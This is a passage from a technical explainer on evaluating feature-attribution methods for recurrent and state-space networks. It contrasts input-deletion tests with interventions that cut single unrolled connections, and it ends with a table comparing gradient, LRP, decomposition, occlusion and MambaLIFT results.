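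Recent tests on time series often use networks without recurrence. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (2026) compares ten methods on five networks, none of which is an LSTM, GRU or state-space model. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) uses convolutional networks and artificial series with known answers. When the classes differed in the height of a raised segment, integrated gradients scored 0.435 for one class in one network, and the plain gradient scored 0.134. When they differed in the segment's length, integrated gradients scored 0.038 and the plain gradient 0.190. *TimeSliver* (2026) reports scores between 0.36 and 0.73 out of 1 for integrated gradients at finding the important timesteps in four artificial datasets. These results show that the ranking of methods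 can depend on which feature distinguishes the classes, but they don't settle the ranking for LSTMs.

### Why removing inputs doesn't test the route

A deletion test changes an input and records the output but not what happens in between, so it can't show whether a method has found the right chains.

In the earlier pair of networks with identical neuron scores, A and B each feed only themselves in the first network and feed each other in the second. Removing x_1 lowers the output from 8 to 4 in both. Suppose one method explains the first network by its own two chains from x_1, a second method explains it by the other network's two chains, and both assign each chain a contribution of 2. Both methods then give x_1 a score of 4 and would get the same result in any deletion test on the inputs, even though the second method's chains use connections that don't exist in the first network.

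In the subtraction test, gradient-times-input and LRP gave nearly the same scores to the two numbers, even though gradient-times-input includes all chains through the gates and LRP removes them. Knowing the right answers therefore doesn't show which method better describes the route through the network.

The pointing tests have the same limitation, because a method can identify the subject of a sentence without showing which cells carried the subject's grammatical number to the verb. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* raises a related objection to explaining a time-series model with one score per reading. It proposes a criterion called DAG-faithfulness (after directed acyclic graphs) and relates it to causal models of time series.

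### Cutting one connection at one timestep

Testing a chain requires an intervention inside the unrolled network. In the original two-neuron network, with inputs 2, 1 and 1, A_1 sends 0.5 × 2 = 1 to B_2. If we set that amount to zero, B_2 falls from 4 to 3, A_3 rises from 1 to 1.5, and B_3 falls from 6 to 5. The output falls by 0.5, which equals the total of the two chains through this connection.

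We have to cut only this copy of the connection. Setting the shared weight from A to B to zero would also cut the copy from A_2 to B_3, and the output would fall by 1.5.

To isolate the chain A_1, B_2, A_3, we let A_3 receive the lowered value of B_2 while B_3 still receives the original one. A_3 is then 1.5 and B_3 stays at 6, so the output rises from 7 to 7.5, which confirms the chain's contribution of −0.5. The compression test on the agreement network also intervened on a route, but that route was a whole gate-level chain.

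The effect of a large intervention need not match the chain weights. A_2 sends 2 to A_3 through a connection with weight 1, so the derivative predicts that cutting the connection will lower the output by 2. The output falls by only 1, because A_3 switches off, as it did when we reset A_2. Reducing the amount sent by a tenth lowers the output by 0.2, as predicted. The small change tests whether the derivative is right, but we need the full cut to test whether it predicts what happens without the connection. Gates add another difference, because changing both factors of a product has a joint effect that neither slope includes.

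Kakati and Puhan found a large gap of this kind in VMamba-T. They replaced parts of the recurrent computation with their values on a reference input and compared the change in the output with MambaLIFT's relevance. When the reference was noise, the rank correlation between the two over individual blocks was 0.29 for the content entering the state and −0.11 for what the state carried forward. Across the network, MambaLIFT attributed 30% of the output difference to the carried memory. Blocking that memory should therefore have lowered the output, but on average it raised the output by 29% of the difference. For tiny changes, and without the γ rule, relevance matched the measured effect of the intervention to within 0.14%.

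Their scores were complete and did well in the deletion test, so neither property guarantees that an internal part's score predicts the effect of removing that part. For a chain, the effect also depends on what replaces the original signal, such as zero, an average or the value from another sequence. A useful test would therefore compare predicted and measured effects for many chains, using changes of several sizes and more than one replacement.

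The table compares the methods by their results on inputs. Every method also needs at least one ordinary run of the network.

| Method | What it recovered in tests | Backward passes | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | The subject of a verb, better than chance but unreliably | 1 | Can't separate evidence for and against; vanishes at saturated units |
| Gradient-times-input | Both numbers in addition and subtraction | 1 | Vanishes at saturated units; near or below random on several Mamba tests |
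| Integrated gradients | Letter pairs in the counting network; usually the subject of a verb | 1 per point on each line | Depends on the baseline; can step over a sudden change |
| LRP, all to the signal | Both numbers in subtraction; the subject; the matching bracket | 1, with modified rules | Misses inputs that act only through gates; can stop at a cell that holds zero |
| LRP, equal split in an LSTM | Little in the arithmetic or review tests | 1, with modified rules | Fails even on addition |
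| Contextual decomposition | Both numbers in addition; influential words in reviews | None, but 1 forward run per word or phrase | Fails on subtraction |
| Occlusion | Both numbers in addition; influential words in reviews | None, but 1 forward run per input | Misses repeated evidence; creates unfamiliar inputs |
| MambaLIFT | Influential image regions | 1 per reference, usually 4 | Internal scores poorly predict large interventions |
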